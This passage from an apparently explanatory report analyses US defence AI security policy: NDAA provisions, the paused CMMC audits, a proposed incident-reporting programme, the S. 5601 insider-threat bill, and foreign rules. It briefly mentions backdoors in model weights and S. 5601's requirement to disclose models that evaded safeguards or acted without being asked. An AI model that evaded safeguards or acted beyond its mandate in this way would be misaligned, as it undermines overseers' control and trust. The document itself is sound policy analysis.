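Neither the section 1512 policy nor the August report appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Pentagon may still have delivered both, because the act requires it to send the report to two committees but not to publish it. Three weeks before the report was due, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described it as still owed. The NSA may issue its guidance in classified form and has no deadline, so outsiders may not learn whether the guidance exists.

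Section 1513 required only a status update to Congress by 16 June. Crowell & Moring compare the AI framework with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's programme for checking contractors' security. CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for 2020 and took effect in November 2025. At that pace, the AI framework would reach contracts in late 2031.

Congress told the Pentagon to build the AI framework on existing programmes such as CMMC, part of which is now on hold. Since November 2025 contractors have had to assess how well they protect sensitive unclassified information. From 10 November 2026, many would have needed a certificate from an outside assessor. The Pentagon suspended that requirement on 13 July, according to CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026). Contracting officers were told in a memo of 3 September to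 remove outside assessments from contracts, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

Contractors must still protect defence information and assess themselves, and the government will inspect selected companies, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). But if the Pentagon added AI requirements to CMMC today, it would mostly have to trust suppliers' own answers. A company might sincerely report that its model weights were on a few guarded servers, unaware of a copy on an engineer's laptop. An outside assessor might find that copy, but even a full audit would not reveal a backdoor in the weights, because CMMC examines a company's networks and procedures.

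### The reporting programme in the House bill

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a subcommittee proposal from May that would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Soldiers, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could report problems in good faith without punishment. One official would decide whether each problem needed a response across the defence department, within one programme or locally. If a problem affected the whole department, the official would have to confirm that the planned safeguards were in place before the system could stay in use.

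The bill's definition of an incident includes near misses. The chatbot report that nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship would probably qualify, even though nobody attacked the chatbot. Staff could therefore file a report without first deciding whether they had found an attack or a fault.

Theft fits the bill's definition of an incident less well. The definition covers events in which an AI system causes harm, could have caused serious harm, exceeds its approved limits or performs badly. A model does none of these things when a spy copies its weights. Staff might report the weakness that let the spy in, because the bill also covers vulnerabilities, but they could reasonably conclude that another office was responsible for the theft itself.

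The Pentagon would have to send Congress an unclassified report every year from 2027 to 2031, giving the number of incidents and vulnerabilities and the main trends. These reports would give the public its first regular count of problems in American military AI. The count might rise at first only because more people had learned how to report problems.

The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). MeriTalk confirms that the bill included the reporting programme. Eight days before the House vote, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version, mainly over the war with Iran. On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune began the process of advancing a bill that may include both the defence act and government funding, which runs out on 11 December. Thune said that negotiators might release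 the text that weekend, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026). The programme is therefore still a proposal, and negotiators could drop it from the final text.

### S. 5601 and the largest suppliers

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, S. 5601, on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it covers companies that have, or are seeking, Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. To be covered, a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research in the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did.

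The Senate bill would require covered companies to tell the Pentagon how they vet staff, deal with insider threats, control access and protect their model weights, and to recertify this information at least every 90 days. They would also have to disclose cases in which a model had evaded safeguards or acted without being asked, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. They would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model.

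A Pentagon contract clause already gives suppliers 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects protected defence information. The weights of an ordinary commercial model may not count as such information, so S. 5601 would fill a gap. The notice would usually come too late to stop a theft, because the reporting period starts only when the company notices the theft. But it would give the Pentagon time to look for attacks that the thief might prepare with the stolen copy, and to warn commanders who use the same model.

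The bill requires companies to report their insider-threat measures but not to adopt any. A company could report weak vetting and still comply, although the Pentagon could then count this against it when awarding contracts. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026), offered to the House in June, is a milder version with voluntary guidance and no duty to report incidents.

The two tests would probably leave out many companies whose work an attacker could corrupt. A firm that labels drone pictures is unlikely to have $100 million in AI contracts. Domino's mine-hunting contracts may exceed that sum, but the company would also have to meet the research test to be covered, and a small sonar model would probably not be enough. Section 1513 has no such thresholds and could reach both firms once its framework exists.

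S. 5601 is with the Senate Armed Services Committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The idea could still survive, because Banks has described a duty to report insider threats as part of the defence act, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*.

### British, European, NATO and Chinese rules

Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption ends if the system is also used for civilian work. Companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must protect them against intruders and report serious incidents to the European Commission. A European army that buys one of these models benefits indirectly from the civilian rules, but those rules do not cover a vehicle-recognition model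 that a contractor built only for military drones. Security requirements for that model depend on national rules and the contract.

Britain has no general AI law. The Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, dates from November 2024 and covers security along with safety, law and ethics. It binds the ministry's own projects and makes named senior officers responsible for them. In 2025, a year before the Pentagon suspended its outside checks, Britain launched Defence Cyber Certification for suppliers, with four levels and outside assessors. Like CMMC, the scheme assesses a company's general cybersecurity and does not test its models.

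NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and revised its AI strategy in 2024. One principle calls for testing a system's safety, security and robustness throughout its life. The principles are political commitments that members carry out through their own rules, so NATO cannot use them to force a supplier to report. NATO bought its own version of Palantir's Maven in 2025. Section 1513 covers only technology that the Pentagon acquires, so it would protect NATO's version only to the extent that Palantir secures it in the same way as the Pentagon's.

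China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law leave the rules for military networks and data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public. Because the commission publishes little about its security requirements, outsiders cannot tell whether Chinese military AI faces stricter checks than American systems. A civilian rule in force since September 2021 gives makers of network products 48 hours to report a newly discovered flaw to the industry ministry, a shorter limit than any in S. 5601. The rule can speed up repairs, but it also gives the Chinese state early knowledge of flaws in software that foreign armed forces may use.

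### The dispute over speed and cost

Pentagon leaders argue that security paperwork keeps good suppliers out and new technology away from troops. When the department suspended CMMC's outside assessments, Michael Duffey, its acquisition chief, said the change would remove "paralyzing costs". The decision drew on government estimates, reported in IBTimes UK's *Pentagon CMMC Pause Explained* (2026), that more than 120,000 small contractors would have needed certificates from only about 100 approved assessors. At one company a week, each assessor would have needed about 23 years to assess 1,200 companies.

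The shortage of assessors is a strong argument for delay. Cost is a weaker argument for dropping outside assessments. The Small Business Administration put the average cost at about $593,800 with an outside assessor and $388,600 without one. If the two groups of companies are comparable, self-assessment still costs about 65% as much as an outside assessment, and most of the expense would come from securing the company's systems and documenting the work, which the Pentagon still requires.

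A small company can still struggle with the cost. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person firm, told a House subcommittee in November that his company had received a quote of just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee, to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems. He did not want Congress to "lower the bar", but he and other witnesses asked the Pentagon to mark more clearly which information needs protection, so that a machine shop would not have to secure a whole package of drawings because of one sensitive page.

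The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That share may overstate support for the pause, because companies that disliked the programme had more reason to respond. In a separate survey, 78.2% of contractors were continuing towards certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Redspin, which ran the survey, sells assessments, so its figure may overstate contractors' commitment to certification.

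None of this evidence shows that the largest AI suppliers need relief. For a company that has spent $1 billion on AI research, $593,800 is about 0.06% of that sum. Time may matter more to these companies and their military users than money. Courtney (2026) points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that programme managers must reconcile the January memo's 30-day target for new models with the act's security duties. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

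Lawfare suggests the Pentagon's wartime approach to risk could lead it to assess AI models with less concern for safety than Congress intended, but sees more agreement on cybersecurity. The memo's waiver board cannot cancel the section 1512 policy, which the law requires, but it may be able to waive particular tests that the Pentagon chose to include.

Supporters of stricter checks can cite the flaws in the hurried first NGC2 prototype as evidence that haste is dangerous, but the quick repairs the Army reported suggest that a review need not cause a long delay. Slow approval has not guaranteed security, since the National Guard network that Salt Typhoon broke into was neither new nor experimental. Delay can also keep an older language model in service when its replacement resists prompt injection better.

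The House committee's bill would create a framework to put new models on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms within 30 days of their public release, after adversarial tests and a supply chain review. Reviewers could reuse earlier approvals, which makes sense for the servers and login system but not for new model weights. The Senate committee would make the services follow one approval process, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. That could save a supplier from proving the same thing to both the Army and the Navy, without removing any test.

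No public data compare how long the Pentagon took to approve its AI systems with how many flaws appeared afterwards. The House committee's bill would require annual figures on approval times and reported incidents. If the Pentagon broke these down by system, Congress could check whether the systems approved fastest had more incidents.
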